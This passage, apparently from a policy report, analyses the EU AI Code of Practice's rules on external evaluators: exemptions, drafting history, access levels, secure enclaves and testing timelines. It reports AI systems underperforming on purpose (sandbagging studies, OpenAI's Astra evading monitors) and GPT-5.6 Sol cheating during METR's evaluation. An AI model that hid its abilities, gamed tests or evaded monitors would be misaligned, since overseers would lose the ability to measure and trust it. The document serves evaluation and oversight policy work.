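A rival's closed model will rarely qualify as a reference model, because the Signatory won't have its weights. The Signatory's own models from before July 2025 can qualify even if no outsider ever tested them. That concession mattered a lot when the Code was new, but it matters less as models improve, because an old reference model can exempt only models that are about as weak as it is. A newer reference model may not have had an outside test either, since a developer that looked for an evaluator and didn't find one can still complete the full assessment.

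The new model must then meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. First, the Signatory cannot reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model's scores on relevant, lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the Signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Third, there are no known differences between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, that could foreseeably materially increase the risk. The Signatory must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

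The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". "Proven" is too strong, because the developer makes the comparison itself and doesn't need anyone's agreement before release.

Suppose a developer has a reference model that outside evaluators have tested for all four specified risks. The developer plans to release a smaller, cheaper model, then a more capable one later in the year. The scores below are invented and are out of 100, with one benchmark for each risk.

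| Risk | Reference model | Smaller sibling | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 60 | 52 | 71 |
| Loss of control | 39 | 28 | 52 |
| Cyber offence | 44 | 31 | 61 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 63 | 58 |

#### The smaller sibling

The sibling model scores well below the reference model on three of the risks, so the developer probably doesn't need outside evaluators for those. It scores five points higher than the reference model on manipulation, perhaps because the developer trained it for friendly conversation. The developer needs an outside evaluator for manipulation unless it can show that the increase is minor and adds no material risk.

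Lower scores aren't always enough to qualify for the exemption. If the sibling costs a tenth as much to run, a criminal could make ten times as many hacking attempts for the same money, and the Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk. Publishing the sibling's weights would be a more serious difference, because users could then remove the safeguards. A developer that had kept the reference model's weights private would struggle to claim the exemption, even if the sibling were much weaker.

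#### The more capable successor

The successor needs outside evaluators for weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, because increases of 11 to 17 points are not minor. Better safeguards don't change this, since the model has to pass every part of the comparison, including the benchmarks. Its manipulation score is equal, but to be exempt there, the developer would have to explain why a model it knows to be more capable in general isn't also more persuasive.

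Two models can also score equally because a benchmark has become too easy. If both scored 98, the test couldn't show which was more dangerous. The Code partly guards against this by requiring benchmarks that are at least state of the art.

Gradual increases in capability are harder to police. A developer might release a new version every two months, each one point better at hacking than the last, and treat every increase as minor, even though the total after a year would be six points. The Code doesn't make clear whether a model that relied on the exemption can become the reference for the next one. The AI Office could prevent this by asking developers to compare each new version with the last one that outsiders tested.

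A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risk was never acceptable. The Signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped, including any outside evaluation. Customers could keep using the exempted model in the meantime.

### How the drafters arrived at this rule

The AI Act says much less than the Code about outside evaluators. Article 55 doesn't specify who must evaluate a model. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says providers should test "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

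The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, went well beyond this. Signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The draft listed no exemptions, though the drafters asked readers when outside assessment might be unnecessary or counterproductive. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act contained no such requirement and questioned who could test the most complex models.

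The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) then narrowed the duty considerably. A provider needed outside assessors for a risk only if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no assessor, it could rely on internal assessments. The drafters explained that providers feared the requirement would be onerous in an immature field and could become pre-approval of models in practice. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters presented their compromise as an interpretation of recital 114 that specified when outside assessment was appropriate. They also clarified that providers could disagree with assessors' recommendations and that assessors didn't have to be based in the EU.

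In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored outside assessment as the default, requiring it before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Having a strong in-house team was no longer a reason to skip it. The draft also introduced "safe originator models", a forerunner of the reference models in Appendix 2. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face welcomed the draft's effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models.

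The final text kept that default but moved it from a separate commitment to an appendix. It also narrowed the outsiders' task from "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" in the third draft to model evaluations alone in Appendix 3.5. The broader assessments could have covered the developer's reasoning about how likely and how severe the harm would be. A developer can therefore meet the Code's requirement by having outsiders test what the model can do, and still judge on its own how dangerous those capabilities are.

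#### The case against a mandatory rule

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that outside assessment should be optional. Its main legal argument was that recital 114 lets a provider choose internal or external testing. It also argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders could assess these risks, and that nobody had well-supported criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. For these reasons, it said, compulsory testing would take up the time of scarce safety staff without clearly improving safety. The submission accepted that the Code could encourage outside assessment when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. It also proposed counting other forms of outside help, such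 as contributions to internal tests and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

The recital's "or" makes it hard to argue that the Act requires every provider to use outside evaluators. The legal point is weaker as an objection to the Code, because the Code is voluntary. The Code also exempts providers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one, which addresses the shortage of evaluators more directly than making the whole duty optional would.

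#### The case for a mandatory rule

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) compared relying on internal tests to letting companies write and grade their own exams. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as cases in which profit incentives and conflicts of interest undermined internal checks. EU law already requires outside scrutiny of medical devices, some machinery and very large online platforms, and they asked why the most powerful AI models should be exempt when syringes and boilers are not.

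The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can check a boiler against detailed technical standards, which dangerous-capability testing mostly lacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found little consensus on how outsiders should assess frontier models or what should happen to their results. Soder and Oueslati argued more convincingly that the lack of standards strengthens the case for outside evaluators. Without fixed standards, testers have wide discretion over their methods, so a developer has more room to choose a test that its model will pass. They also argued that small European firms building products on these models can't demand evidence of safety from a giant supplier, and would benefit if an independent evaluator had already checked the model.

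Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made a similar comparison with cars, where regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of certifying each vehicle that contains it.

Soder and Oueslati wanted only one exemption, for providers that couldn't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final Code includes this exemption and gives a search of 20 business days, the same length, as an example. But the drafters also kept the exemption for similarly safe models, which will likely cover many more releases.

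### Is outside evaluation mandatory?

For a Signatory's new flagship model, it generally is. For many other models, it isn't. The claim that the Code makes outside evaluation mandatory depends on four premises:

1. The provider relies on the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act.
2. The model doesn't qualify for an exemption as similarly safe or safer.
3. The provider can find a qualified evaluator.
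4. That evaluator is independent.

A provider can refuse to sign the Code, or sign and later leave, as Twitter left the EU's disinformation code in 2023. A Signatory also gives up some freedom without getting complete legal safety, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies still have good reasons to stay. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that firms overwhelmingly adopted earlier EU codes, including the one on disinformation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that left the Code just before a launch to avoid an outside test would invite that scrutiny.

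A Signatory might instead apply the exemption for similarly safe models too broadly, since it chooses the benchmarks and makes the comparison itself. This would be difficult with a flagship model, because the company would have to tell the AI Office that the model was no more dangerous than its predecessor while telling customers how much more it could do. Officials would find it harder to spot a comparison that understated the risk of a minor update or a specialised model.

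Developers may struggle to find an evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes significant shortages of money, capacity and information among outside evaluators, and several developers may want the same experts at the same time. But the leading developers have worked with groups such as METR for years, and the Code doesn't restrict them to evaluators in Europe. These developers would have trouble convincing the AI Office that they couldn't find anyone to test a model for hacking ability. That claim would be easier to believe for tests related to nuclear weapons, because much of the expertise is inside governments.

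Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that developers control the terms whether they invite evaluators in or pay them. A definition of independence that excluded everyone working on those terms would defeat its own purpose, because every search for an evaluator would fail and Signatories could release their models without any outside test. It makes more sense to accept evaluators with limited ties to developers and reduce the developers' influence over them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists proposals for doing so, including pooled funding, a regulator's list from which evaluators rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

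Anthropic and OpenAI raised a new question about the definition in September 2026, when they promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. These evaluators would depend on the developer for building passes, computers and access to models. That alone shouldn't disqualify them, because any outsider needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model. They would lose their independence if the developer could also edit their conclusions or end the arrangement over an unwelcome one. Disputes over publication have already begun, and the AI Office has used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

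## What counts as adequate access to the model

Under Appendix 3.4, point (1), of the EU Code, the people who test a model must have "adequate access to the model to conduct the model evaluations". This may include access to the model's activations, gradients and logits, its chains of thought, other technical details, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Appendix 3.5 extends the provision from the developer's own teams to external evaluators.

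All of these go beyond what researchers call black-box access, in which an evaluator sends the model a prompt and reads the answer, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them.

### What each kind of access can show

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which software turns into a probability. Someone who queries the model sees only the token that the software picked. If a model answering a multiple-choice question about laboratory work gives the wrong option a probability of 51% and the right one 49%, and the software always picks the likeliest token, the model will get the question wrong every time. Only the logits will show how close it came. Logits can also greatly reduce the amount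 of testing needed, because without them an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts. They help less with long tasks such as hacking, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target computer responds.

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another as it processes text. An evaluator can record them while the model answers honestly and while it lies when told to, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe later classifies a wrong answer in a biology test as a lie, the model may have been hiding what it knew. Evaluators can also alter the activations partway through an answer and watch how the output changes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) catalogues this technique and many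 others by the access they need.

Gradients measure how much the model's output would change if someone slightly altered part of the input or one of the weights. An evaluator looking for a prompt that gets past the model's refusals can use them to see which changes bring the prompt closer to working, and without them has to rely on trial and error. Gradients can also help expose a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model behave differently. Fine-tuning uses gradients too, but a developer can let evaluators fine-tune the model through an interface that doesn't reveal the gradients.

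A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. It can show whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it, was refusing, or was failing on purpose. But the model may not write down its real reasons. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform, could do so without alerting even monitors designed to catch this.

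The version with the fewest safety mitigations is often a helpful-only version, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. If an outside evaluator gives 100 hacking tasks to the version meant for release and it refuses 30, the evaluator can't tell how many of those 30 it could solve for a criminal who got around the refusals. The Code calls for a helpful-only version only "if it exists", so a developer doesn't have to build one. But some version always has the fewest mitigations, and a developer without a helpful-only model could still offer a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) from before safety training.

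### How much deeper access changes a finding

Two recent experiments measured what evaluators gain from deeper access. Both are relevant to whether an outsider can trust a low score, though neither tested a closed frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five versions of an open model, two of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team first spent 160 person-hours with access to the models' answers and activations but no permission to train them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

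Fine-tuning was much better at bringing out hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer always restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart. This matters less for a capability evaluation, because the developer needs to know how much the model can do, whatever the reason for its first score. One example is also unlikely to teach a model much that it couldn't already do. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had trained their sandbagging models to underperform unless a password was present, and that a model that hides its abilities without such training might be harder to unlock.

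*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied an auditor's access, data and computing power separately and measured the effect of each. In one task, a probe tried to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

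| What the probe could use | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, activations from one layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, activations from one layer | 0.98 |

Seeing one layer therefore helped more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could give an auditor most of the benefit without opening the whole model. However, even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the probe's training data. An evaluator who relied on such a probe to rule out sandbagging in a new model would be taking a large risk.

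In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the small models' final yes-or-no predictions could do no better than chance at detecting these swaps, however much data they had. Detection improved when they could see the raw score and the internal layers. Outside evaluators face a similar problem when they have to trust the developer about which model is answering.

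Deeper access mattered least when the auditor was estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. It reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Goyal and colleagues explain that a gap between averages is already visible in the outputs. The same is probably true of a capability score such as 34 tasks out of 100, which is also calculated from outputs. An outsider can check that score by querying the model, but deeper access becomes important if they suspect the model could score higher.

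### What "adequate" and "as appropriate" require

The Code doesn't define "adequate" access, but it requires access to be adequate for evaluations under Appendix 3. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example. Evaluators must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. If a developer sells fine-tuning, a criminal could buy it. An external evaluator that can't fine-tune the model then lacks adequate access, because it can't carry out the test the Code describes.

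The list of activations, gradients and the rest is more loosely worded. It begins "including, as appropriate". Since "including" sets a minimum in the Code, that word alone would have made every item compulsory. "As appropriate" takes much of that back. The European Commission's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, by any of these means:

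- best practices, meaning the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at assessing and reducing systemic risk
- the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice
- more innovative methods that go further still

A developer can therefore withhold access that an evaluation doesn't need, but it would find it hard to defend offering the same access for every risk. An evaluator testing a model's hacking ability may have little use for gradients if it already has a helpful-only version, chains of thought and fine-tuning. An evaluator testing whether a model would evade human control has a much better case for access to activations, because the model might be concealing something.

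Whichever of the glossary's options a Signatory picks must be suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, so it cannot simply pick the least demanding one. The Code's first recital adds that appropriate measures "will often require Signatories to adopt at least the state of the art", except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer could rarely claim that about a new flagship model. The definition of best practice is also partly circular, because it depends on what developers accept among themselves. If they all gave evaluators very little access, they could try to call that best practice.

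#### The security limits

Under the last sentence of point (1), Signatories judging whether heightened access is adequate "will take into account the potential risks to model security" and put appropriate security measures in place. A developer can cite those risks to argue for less access. But the requirement to put security measures in place suggests that the normal response to a risk is to protect the access, and a developer that refused a request without considering any safeguards would have followed only part of the sentence.

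Appendix 3.5 also makes the duty to give access "without prejudice to Appendix 4.4, point (1)", so the duty doesn't override that point's measures against insider threats. The point calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. A developer may therefore insist on vetting an evaluator before giving it such access. An evaluator that only sends prompts through a locked-down interface and receives answers or logits can't read the weights, so the clause gives the developer little reason to delay that kind of access. The clause also doesn't excuse a developer that starts background checks too late to finish them before launch.

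### Who decides, and whether an evaluator can enforce it

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders' access to frontier systems still depends on developers' discretion, and that grey-box and white-box access is "currently highly limited".

The AI Office can review a Signatory's decision about how much access to give an evaluator. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, a Signatory must record the key decisions in its risk assessment. If it relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, it must also record why it chose it. It must show these records to the AI Office on request. Officials could ask why an evaluator received no fine-tuning access and reject a weak answer. But they might not ask until the model is on the market, when a better evaluation can no longer inform the decision to release it.

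An evaluator can't enforce point (1) itself. The Code contains commitments by Signatories and gives evaluators no right to demand access or appeal a refusal. An evaluator therefore has to get what it needs into its contract before it starts work. It can also refuse to begin, which would leave the developer to find another evaluator or explain to the AI Office why it has no outside evaluation. If the evaluator goes ahead with poor access, it can state in its report what it couldn't test, provided the contract lets it publish that.

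*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a rule that would make it harder for developers to refuse access. Evaluators working inside a company would have the same access as its own staff doing similar risk assessments. The developer would also have to give them any further information they requested, unless it had a specific reason to refuse and told them what it was. Equal access is easier to check than adequate access. For example, if the developer's own team used activations to test for sandbagging, the company could hardly claim that outside evaluators didn't need them.

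### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues try to clarify this wording. They point out that the Code calls for appropriate access without specifying what that means in practice, and that developers and evaluators have no common way to describe the access an evaluator received. Two companies can both report "external testing" when one let evaluators query the model for a week and the other let them fine-tune it and see its log-probabilities (logits converted into probabilities on a logarithmic scale).

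They therefore propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it, and includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, checkpoints from training, helpful-only versions, chains of thought, and the ability to switch safety filters on or off | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
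| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the software picks tokens, log-probabilities, and the responses of the safety filters | Models with significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards an objective that the evaluator defines, and direct access to the safety filters | Step-changes in capability, or cases where the release decision depends on the result | More innovative |

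At AL1, evaluators can find obvious vulnerabilities and provide basic assurance. They can only sample the model's answers, so their results depend heavily on the quality of their prompts. AL2 lets them build tests for the particular model, draw firmer statistical conclusions and use fine-tuning to get a more reliable upper limit on what it can do. AL3 lets them look for hidden abilities directly by examining or altering the model's internal state. Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026.

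One argument for AL1 as the minimum relies on Measure 3.5 of the Code, which already requires developers to give external evaluators the least restricted versions of the model and its chains of thought for monitoring after release. On this argument, the security risks before release are likely similar, so evaluators should have the same access then.

AL1 looks too low as a minimum for a flagship model, though. It doesn't include fine-tuning, which the Code gives as an example of state-of-the-art elicitation, and Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice isn't necessarily enough to comply. AL2 is a better reading of the Code for a model with major new abilities, and Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly feasible for developers. Even AL2 leaves out activations and gradients, which are both listed in point (1).

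They acknowledge that they based the levels on public information, which may not match the access companies actually provide, and that people can reasonably read the Code differently. The levels will also change. If developers start giving embedded evaluators the "employee-like" access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, some of AL3 could become the state of the art, and the AI Office could expect more from other developers.

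### The developers' objections and the technical replies

Developers worry most about losing the weights, since anyone who obtains a copy has the model without paying for its training and can remove its safeguards. But evaluators can have white-box access without receiving a copy. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever analysis they like on a model that stays on the developer's servers. Some risk remains. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used information from deeper access to reconstruct parts of a model, and in some cases its weights.

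Trade secrets are harder to protect. Log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A helpful-only version also creates a security risk, because a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack.

Many leaks can happen without malice. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote evaluations by the attacker's resources and by how much intent each threat requires. The threats range from state espionage, through an evaluator carelessly storing credentials in an unsecured folder, to someone accidentally posting an access key in public.

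Charnock and colleagues propose fairly ordinary safeguards for most of this, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, records of who did what, and non-disclosure agreements. Developers may not have the staff time for these, so they also suggest standard terms and a single company contact for the evaluators. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality agreements must not weaken protections for whistleblowers.

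Some safeguards interfere with testing. Appendix 4.3 of the Code suggests limiting the rate of a model's output to make its weights harder to steal, but an evaluator who needs thousands of attempts can quickly reach that limit. A developer could also log the evaluator's prompts to guard against misuse of a helpful-only version, but Appendix 3.5 forbids Signatories to undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. The two sides could agree to have an independent third party keep the logs and open them only if it suspects misuse.

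#### Working on site

An evaluator on the developer's premises can use company computers on the company's network, so no access key has to travel over the internet. Tlaie and Farrell preferred this arrangement in 2025 but thought it was not yet feasible, mainly because governments might see foreign inspectors as a threat and no international body existed to oversee them. In 2026, however, private evaluators worked this way in short pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI, by agreement with the developers.

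Having evaluators work on site reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk to trade secrets, since they may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests separate rooms, supervision, checks on any material that leaves the building, and a cooling-off period before evaluators may join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners must already wait a year before taking paid work from banks they have supervised. With strong restrictions like these, evaluators could be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

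#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Tlaie and Farrell judged enclaves the most promising way to keep both sides' material private, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, was far from ready for modern language models.

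A pilot in 2026 went some way towards answering their question. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without showing Google the evaluators' prompts or showing the evaluators the weights. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check it.
2. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in its prompts, both encrypted.
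3. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve the code.
4. It releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, then shuts down.

The evaluators used unpublished prompts on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware. The method also protects the evaluators' tests, because a developer that never sees the questions can't train a later model on them, even by accident.

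The evaluators in the pilot still had to trust Google, because they couldn't inspect the proprietary parts of the code and relied on Google's services to verify the enclave's fingerprint. The test also ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many machines. The evaluators had black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and received answers. An enclave could in principle run an evaluator's probe on the model's activations and release only the result, but nobody has yet shown this on a large closed model.

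Together, these methods weaken the case for refusing AL2. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer fine-tuning and log-probabilities through an interface to vetted users, with strict limits on what they may export. The developer has better reasons to be cautious about AL3, especially over the internet, but most of those are reasons to bring the evaluator on site.

### Which checks each level allows

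Outside evaluators' options depend on the information they receive at each level as well as their access to the model. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer share brief statements about its internal tests at AL1. AL2 adds a detailed description of its methods, and AL3 adds full internal reports and transcripts.

| Level | Reproduction | Fresh test | Re-analysis of records | Document review |
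|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Only if the developer adds its tasks and scoring code, and did no fine-tuning | Yes, using prompts and tools | No | Yes, of brief statements |
| AL2 | Only if the developer adds its tasks and scoring code | Yes, with fine-tuning as well | No | Yes, including detailed methods |
| AL3 | Only if the developer adds its tasks and scoring code | Yes, including a search for hidden abilities | Yes, if the scoring code comes with the transcripts | Yes, of full internal reports |

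Deeper access helps most with running fresh tests. It helps little with reproducing a developer's results, because none of the three levels expressly includes the developer's tasks or scoring code. Suppose a developer got its score of 34 by prompting a helpful-only version of the model. An outsider with AL1 access to that version could reproduce the score if it also had the tasks, the scoring code and the developer's prompts and tools. Without the tasks, even access to every activation and gradient would not be enough. Point (1) of Appendix 3.4 doesn't mention the tasks either, so an evaluator who wants them has to rely on point (2), which covers information.

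## Time, information and computing resources for evaluators

Appendix 3.4, point (2), of the EU Code requires that evaluators receive information "as appropriate" for the risk and the evaluation method. This information includes model specifications (with the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. Points (3) and (4) cover time, computing budgets, staff and engineering help. Appendix 3.5 extends all of these provisions to external evaluators.

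### The developer's tasks and results

The system prompt can explain why a model refused a task. If it instructs the model to avoid malware, a failed hacking task may reveal nothing about the model's ability. Training data can show whether the model was trained on a dangerous subject or had already seen the test questions. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than an outline of its training data, such as a list of excluded topics.

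Test sets and past results matter most for reproducing a developer's findings, but the Code requires the developer to share them only where appropriate, which depends on the evaluation method. An evaluator that plans to rerun the developer's 100 hacking tasks needs those tasks, but the developer can reasonably refuse to share them if the evaluator brings its own. The Code doesn't specify who chooses the method, so a developer that commissions only new tests may never have to hand over a test set.

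The list also omits the scoring code, the developer's prompts and tools, and the transcripts. It is only a minimum, so an evaluator can still ask for these, but must argue that its method requires them. A developer might object that this month's results aren't "past" results. That would be a poor reading of a text meant to help evaluators assess risk, but there is a good reason to delay sharing the results. An evaluator that knows the developer scored 34 may stop looking for mistakes once it gets 33. The developer could hand over its score in a sealed file, to be opened when the outside test is finished.

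Developers withhold tasks mainly because a later model may train on questions that leak online and score well from memory. The European Commission's glossary treats keeping test data out of training as evidence of a sound evaluation, and NIST, the US standards agency, uses blind test data for the same reason. Some material is also dangerous in itself. Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts may identify particular pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. They suggest removing sensitive details that the results don't depend on and limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security.

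These reasons support careful sharing better than they support sharing nothing. The evaluator could pick 30 of the 100 tasks at random and receive only those, with their code and transcripts, while the other 70 stay private. If the scoring code had wrongly failed 20 of the 100, the sample would almost certainly contain at least one of them. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), lists confirming evaluations among the uses of third-party assessments, which is hard to do without seeing any of the tasks.

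### Written assurances

In practice, evaluators have relied heavily on developers' answers to questions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based largely on the Code, sets out what an evaluation team should be told, including:

- whether the developer spent at least one person-week bringing out the model's abilities on complex agent tasks
- whether training silently reduced any dangerous capability
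- whether the developer trained the model's reasoning to look harmless, which would make it less useful as evidence
- whether the developer had worked to raise scores on the relevant tests
- any quirks, such as a model that performs worse at its highest reasoning setting

An outsider could spend a week discovering that last point alone. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to such a checklist made METR more confident that its GPT-5 measurements weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of METR's checks against underestimating the model also relied on specific assurances from OpenAI.

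Assurances mattered even more in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's cheating left METR without a measurement it trusted, so METR judged the model's abilities partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend. METR had tested the model, but this judgment rested on document review. An evaluator can't check most of these assurances, but they commit the developer to a specific statement, and a false statement is more serious than an omission.

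### Protecting the evaluator's own tests

Evaluators also worry about leaks, because when they test a model on the developer's servers, every task they send passes through the developer's systems. Appendix 3.5 therefore bans developers from undermining an evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without permission.

Training on an ordinary benchmark raises a model's score. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer a low score, and could train its next model to refuse the evaluator's 100 hacking tasks. The model would then look safer on the test but be just as able to break into other computers. A safety team could also cause this by accident if it found the prompts in a log, mistook them for misuse and trained the next model to refuse them. Either way, the evaluator could no longer rely on a private test set that may have taken a year to build, after using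 it only once. A developer that saw results during the test could also adjust the model before the test finished.

It is less clear whether a developer may keep logs for routine misuse monitoring without permission. The Code treats unauthorised storage as undermining an evaluation, though a developer might argue that a log nobody reads doesn't undermine anything. Asking the evaluator for permission is safer. The evaluator could allow the developer to keep logs for 30 days for security purposes only, and could release the transcripts of a few tasks if the developer disputes a surprising score.

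The rule has two weaknesses. A developer can make broad permission a condition of the contract, and an evaluator that needs the work may agree. The evaluator also can't see whether the developer has kept a copy, unless the test runs in a secure enclave. The evaluator can partly check for this by holding back half the tasks until the next model. If that model does much worse on the used tasks than on equally difficult new ones, the evaluator has reason to suspect a leak.

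### Is 20 business days a minimum?

Point (3) gives evaluators time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations. The appropriate amount of time depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe the 20 days as a minimum requirement, which overstates it. A developer can give less time if it can show that its case is unlike most, for example because the evaluator is repeating an automated test that it has already run on five similar models. But a developer that allows five days for a new flagship model would need a strong justification, and a busy launch calendar is not one of the factors in point (3). Those factors can also justify more than 20 days, especially for a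 new method.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, as quoted by miclchen, also uses this figure, but says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

The Code also doesn't specify when the 20 days start. The tasks in point (3) include design, and an evaluator can do some of that on an older model. But it can't debug and analyse a test of the new model until it has access to that model, so a developer that counted days before it granted access would need to show that the remaining time was enough.

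### A worked schedule

The schedule below is for a developer that has no evaluator and follows both of the Code's 20-day examples. It assumes ten business days to choose an evaluator, vet its staff and sign a contract, and five to write up and consider the results.

| Business days | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | Public call for evaluators |
| 21–30 | Selection, vetting and contract |
| 31–50 | Testing |
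| 51–55 | Evaluator reports; developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and completes its Model Report |
| 56 | Release, with the Model Report due at the AI Office |

The developer has to open the call 11 weeks before release. Evaluators for different risks can work in parallel, but having one evaluator test two risks in turn would add four weeks. A developer with a standing contract can skip the first 30 days and needs only five weeks.

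#### A late checkpoint

The developer provides a checkpoint on day 31, continues training, and sends a more capable version on day 44. The evaluator then has seven days left to test the version that customers will receive. It can probably rerun its automated tasks, but it may not have time to find out which new prompts or tools bring out the extra ability. If the developer restarts the 20 days, testing ends on day 63 and release moves to day 69.

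An evaluator doesn't always need to restart testing when it receives a new version of the model. If the new version differs only in how politely it refuses requests, the evaluator could use a few spot checks to confirm that its earlier results still hold. If the model has had more training on programming, the evaluator would have good reason to repeat the hacking tests.

#### A compressed release

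After a rival announces a model, the developer moves its own release forward by ten days, to day 46. If the write-up still gets five days, the evaluator loses half its testing time.

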